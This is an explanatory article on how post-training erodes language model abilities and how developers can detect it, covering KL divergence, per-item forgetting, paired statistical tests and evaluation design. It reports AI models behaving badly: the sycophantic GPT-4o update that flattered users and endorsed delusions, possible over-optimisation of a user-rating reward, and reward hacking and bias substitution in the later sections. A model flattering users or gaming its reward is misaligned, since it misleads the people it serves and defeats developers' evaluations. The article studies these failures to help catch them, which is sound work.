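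The model in the earlier example solves a problem with algebra 30% of the time and with a diagram 10% of the time. An always-right policy that keeps this 3-to-1 ratio has a KL divergence from the starting policy of ln(1/0.4), or about 0.92, which is the minimum for any policy that is always right. Fine-tuning on examples that all use diagrams can produce a policy that is also always right but uses only diagrams, with a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30.

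*RL's Razor* proves that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the policy closest to the starting model among the always-right policies that the model can represent. According to Dang and colleagues' analysis, however, a long run without a KL penalty could settle on diagrams alone, as after the fine-tuning.

In the main experiments, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning reward depended only on success, with no KL penalty. The researchers trained dozens of models with each method, varying the settings, and compared those that had learned the new task equally well. They measured older abilities with six benchmarks, including IFEval. These abilities stayed nearly unchanged under reinforcement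 learning but fell under supervised fine-tuning, most sharply after training on mathematics. A robot-control model showed a similar difference.

To test whether distance was the cause, the researchers trained a small image classifier to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and measured how much of its ability to recognise clothes it lost. KL divergence on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

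Supervised training on labels chosen to minimize divergence from the starting model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The protection therefore seems to come from staying close to the starting model, and reinforcement learning is one way to do that. Removing the penalty for wrong answers made little difference, as long as the model still learned from its own responses.

A model trained with reinforcement learning can forget less than one trained with supervised fine-tuning and still lose a skill. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B's compliance fell from 16.0% to 10.5% after reinforcement learning alone, and to 7.9% after supervised fine-tuning. *RL's Razor* also plots older abilities on a single axis, which can hide a decline in one of them, and cautions that it is unknown whether the relationship with KL divergence holds for the largest models.

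Wei and colleagues' tests also did not count how many prompts a model could still get right in repeated tries. They measured average compliance, which showed no loss of instruction-following.

### Learning several tasks in turn

Developers often add skills one after another, and each new round of training can damage the results of earlier ones. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on five sequences of text or visual reasoning tasks, with a mechanical check for each task. Later training lowered scores on earlier tasks by an average of only 2.47 percentage points, but the final models reached 88% of the performance of models trained on all the tasks together.

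Luo and colleagues attribute the modest forgetting to reasoning methods that the tasks share. They compared the gradients of each pair in a sequence of ten text tasks. In about 82% of the pairs, the two gradients pointed in broadly compatible directions, so a small step that helped one task would usually help the other.

Forgetting explained only part of the gap with joint training. The models also learned each new task less well, and gained less from earlier tasks when they began later ones. Replacing some of the new prompts with prompts from earlier tasks closed the gap on average, mainly by improving learning, though forgetting became slightly worse. This worked only when the current model wrote fresh responses to the old prompts. On the text sequence, average final accuracy was 49.9% without old prompts, 63.3% with fresh responses to them, and 47.5% with stored responses from an earlier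 version of the model.

A KL penalty that kept the model close to its state before each task reduced forgetting. Compared with ordinary sequential training, the penalty added 5.4 points to final accuracy by preserving performance on earlier tasks but subtracted 5.0 points by impairing learning of new ones.

Every task in these sequences was a reasoning task that was rewarded at some stage of training. Gradients from two algorithmic puzzles are more likely to point in similar directions than gradients from a puzzle and a request for a short answer in French. The small average loss therefore suggests that developers can add checkable reasoning skills one after another with little loss of earlier ones on average, but it is weak evidence about skills that were never rewarded.

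## Why averages hide the loss

Developers can test a capability and still miss its decline, because they usually read test results as averages. An average over single responses can't show a loss of variety. It can also hide losses that it does include, such as a wrong answer to a question the model used to get right.

### Gains that cancel losses

Accuracy depends on how many questions a model gets right, not on which ones. If a model forgets ten facts during training but starts recalling ten others, its score stays the same.

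Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, compared individual answers before and after training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 256 medical exam questions and tested it on 512 questions from each of four unrelated tests. On average, 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% went from wrong to right, or about 73 losses and 74 gains across all 2,048 questions, so accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points. This was supervised fine-tuning on a new task, so we can't tell from the result how many answers reinforcement learning would change.

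Gains on one test can also offset losses on another. In a separate experiment, Cho and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to classify a text's stance. At one learning rate, its accuracy on the new task rose by 9.7 points and its average on the four unrelated tests fell by 3.0 points. A developer might accept that tradeoff, but the score on the worst-affected test fell by 19.6 points, so the other three must have risen by about 2.5 points on average.

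### A small slice of a large test

Suppose a 2,000-question knowledge test includes 40 questions about rare facts. The model gets 28 of the 40 right before training (70%) and 18 afterwards (45%). If nothing else changes, those ten lost answers lower the overall score by 0.5 points, for example from 70.0% to 69.5%. The standard error of a 70% score on 2,000 questions is about 1 point, so a developer comparing the two averages would probably dismiss the difference as noise.

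On a larger test of 20,000 questions with the same mix, the decline is still 0.5 points, and even at that size each score has a standard error of about 0.3 points. If the developers know which slice to report separately, the same ten answers from the original test become a decline of 25 points. That is more than twice its standard error, even if we treat the two slice scores as independent.

### Weights in a composite score

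Developers often combine several tests into one number, giving more weight to the skills they care about most. The composite then rises whenever the weighted gains exceed the weighted losses:

| Test | Weight | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50% | 60 | 70 |
| Coding | 30% | 50 | 55 |
| Instruction-following | 10% | 80 | 72 |
| Factual recall | 10% | 40 | 30 |
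| Composite | | 57.0 | 61.7 |

With equal weights, the composite score would have fallen from 57.5 to 56.75. If the original weights reflect what the developers value, the developers are right to conclude that the model has improved overall. But they can't tell from the composite that factual recall fell by a quarter.

Developers can also weight an average by accident when they pool tests of different sizes. Suppose a developer pools 5,000 mathematics problems with 200 recall questions. A gain of 2 points in mathematics adds 100 correct answers, and a loss of 20 points in recall removes 40. Accuracy over the pooled questions rises by about 1.2 points, while the average of the two test scores falls by 9.

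### Counting lost and gained items

Developers can find losses that gains offset in the average by comparing results on each question before and after training. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) do this for multiple-choice tests in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They count the share of items that go from right to wrong, which they call forgetting, and the share that go from wrong to right, which they call backward transfer. They argue that facts aren't interchangeable, because remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

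Some of these transitions are only lucky guesses that turned into unlucky ones, or the reverse. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that the model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. For every lucky guess there are then k − 1 wrong ones, so if accuracy is a, lucky guesses make up (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the test. The share of items that luck moves from right to wrong is

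F_chance = (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

The correction subtracts the share of items expected to be lost through luck from the observed share of lost items, and replaces any negative result with zero. Luck produces the same expected share of gains, so the correction subtracts an equal amount from the observed share of gained items.

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, with 15% of items lost and 5% gained. The correction is 0.2/3 × 0.3, or 2%, which leaves 13% lost and 3% gained. (The paper has a similar example, with 10% of items lost, and gives a corrected figure of about 6%. The formula gives 8%.)

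The correction is rough because it treats a lucky guess before training and an error afterwards as independent. A model that has to guess on a question before training often has to guess on it afterwards too. Suppose a model scores 80% on a four-option test, and training doesn't change which questions it has to guess on. It guesses on 26.7% of the questions, and each of those has a 1/4 × 3/4 chance of going from right to wrong, so 5% of all questions do so by luck alone. The formula removes only 1.3%. The correction can also err in the other direction, because a model may tend to pick the same option each time it guesses, which makes lucky transitions rarer. The corrected figures are therefore more useful for comparing models than for counting lost facts.

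### Losses by training stage

Harmon and colleagues applied this method to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks. The table gives the range of corrected totals at each stage:

| Training | Items lost | Items gained |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | 6.4–12.9% | 4.2–6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| Reasoning training, from a pretrained model | 5.4–21.4% | 6.7–15.4% |
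| Reasoning training on little data, from an instruction-tuned model | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| Reasoning training on much data, from an instruction-tuned model | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

The researchers describe most of these losses as low to moderate, and milder than earlier work on forgetting suggests. Larger models usually lost less. In instruction tuning of Qwen2.5, for example, the loss was 8.5% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 6.7% for the 32-billion-parameter one.

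Totals can hide a decline in one area. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, lost 5.4% of items and gained 10.3% compared with its pretrained starting model. In mathematics it lost 1.5% and gained 22.5%, but in the area labelled "culture" it lost 15.7% and gained only 2.9%. That area contains only two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films, so it supports only limited conclusions about cultural knowledge.

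Cancellation occurred within areas too. After further pretraining on code, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model lost 10.9% of the culture items and gained 10.0%.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. They use released models that often went through several kinds of training, and they group supervised and reinforcement training together because the results looked similar. Also, only the pretrained models had worked examples in their prompts.

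A model can lose an item without losing the fact it tests. GRPO-trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct lost 21.4% of items, mainly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes wrote random text in several languages. Some models trained on code gave a number when the test required a letter, or put their answers inside Python programs. Reading a sample of the lost items is the simplest way to find such cases.

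### Noise and paired tests

A model that samples its answers can get a question right one day and wrong the next without any change in its weights. If it answers correctly with a steady probability p, and a developer samples one answer at each of two checkpoints, the chance of going from right to wrong is

p(1 − p)

If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, the chance that it answers correctly the first time and incorrectly the second is p(1 − p), or 25% when p is 0.5. On 200 such questions, a model that took the same test twice would show about 50 losses and 50 gains. Developers can therefore test the starting checkpoint twice to estimate how many losses and gains noise alone produces.

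Even small adjustments outside the model can change many of its answers. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 revise the instructions for smaller models without changing their weights. On 49 questions about hearsay, a rule of evidence in US law, GPT-4o-mini gained eight right answers and lost nine. Some of this was ordinary variation, since answers also changed when the researchers reran an unchanged prompt at a sampling temperature of zero.

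McNemar's test, a standard method from 1947, uses only the items whose result changed. If losses and gains were equally likely, the number of losses would behave like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses, with one toss for each changed item. The p-value is the chance that such tosses would come out at least as lopsided as the actual result. For three of Mitra and Mahmud's comparisons, the test gives:

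| Test and model | Gained | Lost | Net change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following, GPT-4.1 Mini | 12 | 2 | +10 | 0.013 |
| General knowledge, GPT-4o-mini | 31 | 23 | +8 | 0.34 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 9 | −1 | 1.0 |

The first two net changes are nearly the same size, but only the first is clearly larger than chance would produce, because so few other answers changed.

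A paired test can detect a small loss that the average hides. In the 2,000-question example, if the ten lost facts are the only changes, the p-value is 0.002, even though the loss is smaller than the standard error of either average. The test loses this advantage when many other answers also change. If the model loses 80 items and gains 70, the net loss is still ten, but the p-value is about 0.46. Testing only the slice of 40 questions about rare facts can then reveal the loss. If that slice contains 12 of the losses and 2 of the gains, its p-value is 0.013. However, a developer who tests 50 slices at a 5% threshold can expect two or three false alarms, so a suspicious slice needs a second test with new questions.

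McNemar's test can't detect losses and gains that cancel out, because it tests only for an imbalance between them. With 73 losses and 74 gains, as in Cho and colleagues' experiment, the p-value is close to 1 whether or not the individual changes are real.

Repeated sampling can distinguish real changes from noise. Suppose training lowers a model's success rate on one question from 70% to 30%. With one answer from each checkpoint, the answer goes from right to wrong only 49% of the time. With 64 answers from each, the 40-point difference is about five times its standard error.

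Developers who check thousands of questions individually still risk false alarms. At a 5% significance threshold, about 100 of 2,000 unchanged questions could appear to have changed. Developers can use one batch of answers to pick out suspected losses and a fresh batch to confirm them.

### Losses within one training run

Reinforcement learning can make a model forget how to solve some problems of the kind it is being rewarded for solving. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which reads images and text, on difficult visual reasoning problems. They call a problem mastered when all eight rollouts are correct. A mastered problem no longer contributes to the update, but the model can still forget how to solve it while training on others. The researchers call this mix of gained and lost solutions correct-set turnover.

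To measure the loss, researchers sampled 64 answers to each of 700 validation problems before and after training. The average success rate rose from 26.9% to 48.6%, but the success rate fell on 13.0% of the problems. Some of these declines may be noise, because the researchers counted even the smallest drop.

Two of their other measurements are weaker evidence than they appear. During training, validation accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, while the number of problems the model had solved earlier but now got wrong kept rising, to about 190. Noise alone would make this number rise, because a problem with a steady 20% success rate has an 89% chance of being solved at least once in ten checks, yet the model still has an 80% chance of getting it wrong on any one check.

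Qin and colleagues also report that 269 of 1,275 reviews of mastered training problems (21%) contained at least one wrong answer. A model with a steady 97% success rate would make at least one mistake in eight rollouts about 22% of the time.

In a more convincing, controlled comparison, the researchers started from the same checkpoint and had the model review the same mastered problems either immediately or after a delay of 5 to 40 steps. They tested retention with 16 rollouts per problem. The longer the delay, the further retention fell below that of the model that reviewed immediately. Sampling noise affects both groups, so it doesn't explain why the gap grew.

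The proposed remedy, ReMind, puts a quarter of newly mastered problems into a queue. Every five steps, problems from the queue replace up to 10% of the new problems in the batch, and the policy generates fresh rollouts for them. If all the rollouts are correct, the problem leaves the queue. If only some are correct, the update reinforces those, and the problem goes to the back of the queue. Reviews make up about 2% of the training prompts and 3% of total running time.

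| Training | Average score on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9 |
| GRPO | 60.3 |
| GRPO, reviewing random mastered problems | 62.4 |
| GRPO, reviewing random earlier problems | 62.9 |
| GRPO with ReMind | 64.1 |

Three further runs with ReMind averaged 64.2, but the researchers report only one GRPO run for comparison. Reviewing random earlier problems, whether or not the model had mastered them, produced about 70% of ReMind's gain, so ReMind probably doesn't work only by preventing regressions.

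ReMind also reduced the share of validation problems with a lower success rate after training than before, from 13.0% to 10.0%. Among 292 problems that the starting model solved up to half the time, ReMind reduced the number that the trained model never solved in 64 tries from 32 to 20. These results are only suggestive, because each difference is less than twice its standard error if we treat the two models' results as independent. ReMind also reviews only training problems, so it does not directly protect skills that those problems never require.

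### Predicting which items will regress

If an easily computed signal could identify the questions a model will get wrong, developers could concentrate their testing on those. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for such a signal in six pairs of older and newer open models. In one example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

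The researchers tested signals such as the new model's confidence in its answer, the KL divergence between the old and new models' predictions, and the change in internal representations. They scored each signal by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen regression above a randomly chosen answer that stayed right. Scores of 0.5 and 1 correspond to random guessing and perfect ranking.

The best signal depended on the task and the pair of models. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, the new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 among questions the old model had answered correctly. On harder mathematics and on code, measures that compare the two models more often added useful information, although one coding test had only 10 to 17 regressions per pair. Combining several of these measures rarely improved on the best one.

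The old model's hardest questions don't fully account for the regressions, either. The old model's low confidence predicted regressions fairly well on MMLU-Pro, but on that same coding test its prediction scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.64 across the five pairs of comparable models.

Prediction was also harder when Sheng and Lu included questions that the old model had got wrong. The new model's confidence then scored only 0.59 to 0.63 on MMLU-Pro, probably because it is also low on questions that neither model can answer. This matters less to developers with an answer key, who can exclude the questions the old model got wrong.

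*RL's Razor* found that KL divergence predicts how much a model forgets overall, but this doesn't show that KL divergence can identify which individual answers will change. Sheng and Lu studied released versions, which can differ in far more than reinforcement learning, and took one answer from each model by always choosing the most probable next token. A signal might work better between neighbouring checkpoints of one training run, which have more in common, but their experiments didn't test this.

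## How such failures come to light, and which checks could show them earlier

No single signal reliably predicts what a model will get worse at, so developers often learn of a decline from its users. OpenAI has described two such cases in detail. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. A year later the company explained why several of its models kept mentioning goblins.

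### The GPT-4o update

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably worsened the problem, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

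Changing the relative weights of the rewards can have this effect even if neither reward changes. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the user-feedback reward gives them 0.4 and 1.0. If the main reward has 70% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.82 to 0.72. At 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.80 to 0.70.

Before OpenAI launched the update, its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new model, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI also had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, although its researchers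 were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company launched the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B tests were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because their metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. A model that had learned to earn approval would do well on both the reward and the tests, much as a policy that exploits a scorer earns a higher held-out reward.

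OpenAI finished rolling out the ChatGPT update on Friday, 25 April. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that the model supported even delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

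In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release. He argues that the company made its training more complex faster than it expanded its evaluations, and that researchers tend to trust a measurement over a tester's impression. He also infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' ratings and that the policy over-optimised it. This inference is plausible, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it and changed several things at once.

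The case resembles silent reward hacking, but the published evidence doesn't establish all four conditions. OpenAI released no reward curves, so outsiders can't tell whether training and held-out reward both rose. It also gave no sycophancy scores from before and after the update. The fourth condition is the best supported, since the numerical metrics showed no problem, although the testers noticed one.

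### The goblins

OpenAI first saw the other pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company investigated its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the company to include them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. These increases didn't look especially alarming at the time.

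Mentions of goblins rose further with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found them concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. Responses with that personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of ChatGPT's other responses.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the difference. The outputs with these words may also have been more playful in other ways, so this comparison alone can't show that the words themselves earned the extra reward.

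The habit then spread. OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Developers also reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many such mentions in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested that model in Codex, the company's coding tool, and added an instruction against it. Users also noticed, and the Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* (2026) quotes people whose AI agents kept calling software bugs gremlins. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make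 it nerdy* (2026) reports that the discovery of the instruction drew public attention before OpenAI explained the habit.

This is a drift in style. OpenAI published no reward curves for it and presents no evidence that the models lost a capability. The case still shows how a small preference in one reward can change a model's behaviour across several releases without any evaluation score falling sharply.

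### What each check can detect

Users found both problems only after OpenAI had released the models. Five kinds of check could give developers an earlier warning, and they have different blind spots:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed panel of tests outside the reward | Declines in the abilities it covers | Declines in everything else | Writing and maintaining the tests |
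| Many samples per prompt | Lost variety and repeated habits | Errors that leave the spread of answers unchanged | Extra responses |
| Comparison of high- and low-reward outputs | Traits that the reward favours | Skills that decay without affecting the reward | Rewriting and judging responses |
| Blind reading by people | Unexpected changes in tone or judgment | Rare problems and subtle factual errors | Skilled readers' time |
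| KL divergence and entropy | Large changes in the policy | Whether a change is harmful | Very little |

### A fixed panel of tests

A panel is most useful if developers run it on every checkpoint and compare each result with the starting model's. Otherwise a slow decline can look like harmless fluctuations. If each of five checkpoints scores 2 points lower than the one before, no single drop may stand out, but the model has lost 10 points.

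Frequent tests also save computation. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) mentions a run in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A developer who plots accuracy alongside reward can stop such a run early.

The choice of tests matters because closely related abilities can change differently. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and a reward model. They subtracted a penalty for every token to discourage long answers, and did four runs at each of three penalty levels.

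| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, in the model's own words | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 15 points, but accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, didn't change, so a set of benchmarks with MMLU as its only knowledge test would have missed the loss. Without the penalty, TriviaQA accuracy and stated confidence stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the decline. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which a correction removes one unwanted behaviour and optimisation then strengthens another that the reward model also scores highly.

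Lamparth and colleagues also prove that the panel has to test responses from the trained policy. Many benchmarks for reward models use a fixed collection of responses that other models wrote earlier. Even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every response, no score computed from such a collection can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, because the policy may have moved towards responses that the collection doesn't contain. Evaluating the policies trained with and without the correction, on other traits as well as the targeted one, can separate the two outcomes. The researchers caution that even this can't rule out that the problem has moved to a trait outside the panel.

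OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports declines that a panel of evaluations found before release. OpenAI compared gpt-5-main, the faster of its two main GPT-5 models, with GPT-4o on several categories of forbidden content, and the newer model did worse in five. OpenAI attributed three of the declines to noise, but the other two, for threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, were statistically significant. Its researchers read the sexual exploitation outputs and judged the violations to be of low severity. OpenAI released the model knowing about these declines and promised to work on them.

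Outsiders can extend a panel by testing abilities that the developer doesn't. *ContractBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents follow requirements such as waiting, refusing, or preserving data byte for byte. Compliance fell at GPT-5.1 and recovered in later models. Most of GPT-5.1's failures were in preserving data exactly. The paper says training after the shared pretraining stage appears to be the cause, but this remains an inference because outsiders can't inspect that training.

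### Test size and false alarms

A panel with too few questions will miss real declines. If a model's accuracy falls from p₁ to p₂, and the developers test each checkpoint with a separate sample of questions, the number of questions needed per checkpoint is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the decline.

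| Decline | Questions per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 70% to 60% | About 350 |
| 70% to 65% | About 1,370 |
| 70% to 68% | About 8,400 |

A paired test on the same questions usually needs fewer questions than an unpaired one, provided that most answers don't change. Small tests can be misleading. Verma describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500. If a model is right half the time, its score has a standard error of about 8 points with 36 questions and about 2 points with 500.

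Running many tests produces false alarms. If developers run 50 independent checks at the 5% significance level and nothing has changed, they can expect 2.5 false alarms at each checkpoint, with a 92% chance of at least one. Over 20 checkpoints that is about 50 false alarms, though roughly half will look like improvements. Developers who investigate all of them may soon stop taking alarms seriously.

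The Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms by dividing the significance threshold by the number of checks, which here lowers it from 5% to 0.1%. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% with the same power then takes about 770 questions instead of 350.

Another option is to repeat only the checks that raise an alarm, using new questions. About one false alarm in 20 would recur in a second test at the 5% level, which reduces the average number of false alarms per checkpoint from 2.5 to about 0.13. If the second test has 700 questions, it will confirm a real fall from 70% to 60% about 98% of the time, so the two tests together detect 78% of such declines.

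The developers should also test the starting model more than once. If its true accuracy is 70% but it happens to score 73%, every later checkpoint will seem to have lost about 3 points even if accuracy hasn't changed. Because the checkpoints agree with each other, the error will look like a real decline.

Generating the answers takes fairly little compute. Ten tests of 350 questions each require 3,500 responses per checkpoint, less than half the 8,192 that Yu and colleagues' model generated in a single training step. Writing good questions, grading open-ended answers and investigating alarms will probably take more work.

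### Many responses to the same prompt

Some measures, such as pass@k and how much answers differ in meaning, require several responses per prompt. A check with 100 prompts and 16 responses per prompt requires 1,600 responses. Estimating pass@128 on 1,000 problems requires at least 128,000, about as many as Yu and colleagues generated in 16 training steps, so developers may want to do it for only a few checkpoints.

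Large samples can also expose verbal habits, but detecting rare ones takes a lot of text. If "goblin" appears in 1 response in 10,000 and its use then rises by 175%, as it did in ChatGPT, a developer would need about 96,000 responses from each model to detect the change with 80% power, and more if the search covered thousands of other words. A company with heavy traffic can easily collect that many, which may help explain why such habits become noticeable only after release.

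Training provides another large sample without extra generation, because the policy writes thousands of rollouts at every step. Developers can count words, openings and formats in these rollouts and plot the changes. Rollouts show behaviour only on training prompts, so developers need a separate sample to detect a habit that has spread to other prompts. OpenAI found that goblin mentions had spread beyond the Nerdy prompt by tracking them both with and without it.

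### Comparing outputs by reward

The comparison that exposed the Nerdy reward can be run before users complain. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) search for such preferences without choosing the words in advance. A language model reads sampled responses with their rewards and suggests traits that high-scoring responses seem to share. Other models then rewrite responses to add or remove one trait while changing as little else as possible. If the reward model scores the version with the trait higher but a separate judging model picks the one without it, the trait is a suspected bias. The program keeps the most promising candidates, generates variations of them and tests those too.

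The rewrites address a weakness of OpenAI's comparison, which couldn't separate goblins from general playfulness. A rewrite can still change more than the intended trait, so Wang and colleagues used three rewriting models from different companies in the final tests to reduce this risk.

When applied to Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, with prompts on 20 topics, the method produced 17 final candidates, of which 10 held up on unseen prompts. One was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. In a follow-up on questions about invented events, adding false but plausible details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the version with those details only about 16% of the time.

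The results also depended on the prompts. Turning text into a list raised the reward by only 0.02 points across a broad mixture of prompts, which is indistinguishable from zero, but by 2.30 points for how-to requests. A developer who tested only the broad mixture would have concluded that lists did not affect the reward.

A small sample of scored responses can suggest which biases to test for. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used 50 pairs to identify six suspected biases, including preferences for redundant detail and prestigious-sounding language. Developers can also start by testing for known biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist in five high-quality reward models despite earlier attempts to fix them.

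This kind of search can begin before training, so it can give one of the earliest warnings. But Wang and colleagues point out that a policy may never learn a bias if it rarely writes the kind of response that the bias favours. The program's first suggestions are also limited to traits found in at least some of the sampled responses, although later variations can go beyond those traits. For example, the program found the preference for triple spaces by varying a suggestion about typing errors.

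Drift is a more serious problem, because comparing outputs by reward can't reveal the loss of a skill the prompts never require. Developers still need separate tests for skills such as factual recall.

### Blind reading

People can notice a change without knowing in advance what to measure, as OpenAI's testers did. Developers can test these impressions by showing readers pairs of responses, one from the starting model and one from the current checkpoint, without saying which is which. If a reader correctly identifies the checkpoint in 15 of 20 pairs, the probability of doing at least that well by guessing is about 2%. That is good evidence that the models' responses differ, and the reader can then describe how.

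When readers compare replies without knowing which model wrote them, the result depends on what the developers ask. Users in an A/B test usually don't know which model they have either, and they liked the sycophantic GPT-4o, so asking which reply is more pleasant would probably have favoured flattery again. Readers would have had a better chance of identifying the problem if the developers had asked what had changed, or whether the reply would help someone about to make a bad decision.

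Readers will miss rare problems unless they read many responses. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 1% of responses, a reader has to read about 300. At two minutes each, that takes 10 hours per checkpoint, so blind reading is more practical at a few milestones than throughout a run.

People are also unreliable at spotting factual errors. For GPT-5, OpenAI had people check claims that a grading model with web access had already assessed, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. Where they disagreed, OpenAI found that the grader tended to catch more of the real errors. Readers are therefore better suited to judging tone, usefulness and repetition than to replacing a test of factual recall.

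### KL divergence and entropy as alarms

KL divergence and entropy take little compute, so developers can plot them at every step, and a sudden change in either is a good reason to run the checks that need more compute. *RL's Razor* found that KL divergence predicted much of the forgetting in its experiments. But a model also has to change to learn a difficult skill, so a large divergence doesn't show that anything has gone wrong.

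A small divergence isn't proof of safety either. Suppose a model's use of "goblin" rises from 1 response in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 and nothing else changes. The KL divergence is

0.005 × ln(5) + 0.995 × ln(0.995 / 0.999) ≈ 0.004

By comparison, a model that goes from solving a problem 40% of the time to always solving it must have a KL divergence of at least 0.92 on that problem. That improvement would hide the goblins on the KL plot, and they would barely change average entropy either.

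Lamparth and colleagues describe a narrower use for KL divergence. Correcting the reward may produce no change in the policy's true quality or in any tracked trait. In that case, the divergence between the policies trained with and without the correction can show whether they behave alike or differ in a way the panel doesn't measure.

### When a check becomes a target

The main objection to all these checks is that they lose value once developers act on them. A test outside the reward still influences the model if developers use it to choose checkpoints, adjust reward weights or decide which runs to continue. The developers are then optimising the model for the test, though more slowly than the training program would.

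Choosing the checkpoint with the best test score inflates the result. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the developers test each with 350 questions. If the errors are independent, the best checkpoint will score about 74.6% on average. The gain of 4.6 points is due entirely to chance, and a chance gain of that size could hide a real decline of similar size.

A check can become almost useless when a correction is designed to pass it. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method for removing reward models' preference for long answers. Over a large set of prompts, the method reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. This is weak evidence that it worked, because it was designed to remove that correlation. When the researchers compared answers to the same prompt, four of the five corrected reward models favoured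 shorter ones. In three of those four, the link with length was stronger than before the correction.

The same researchers surveyed 30 papers on reducing biases in preference training. None reported enough evidence to show that its method had removed a bias without strengthening another.

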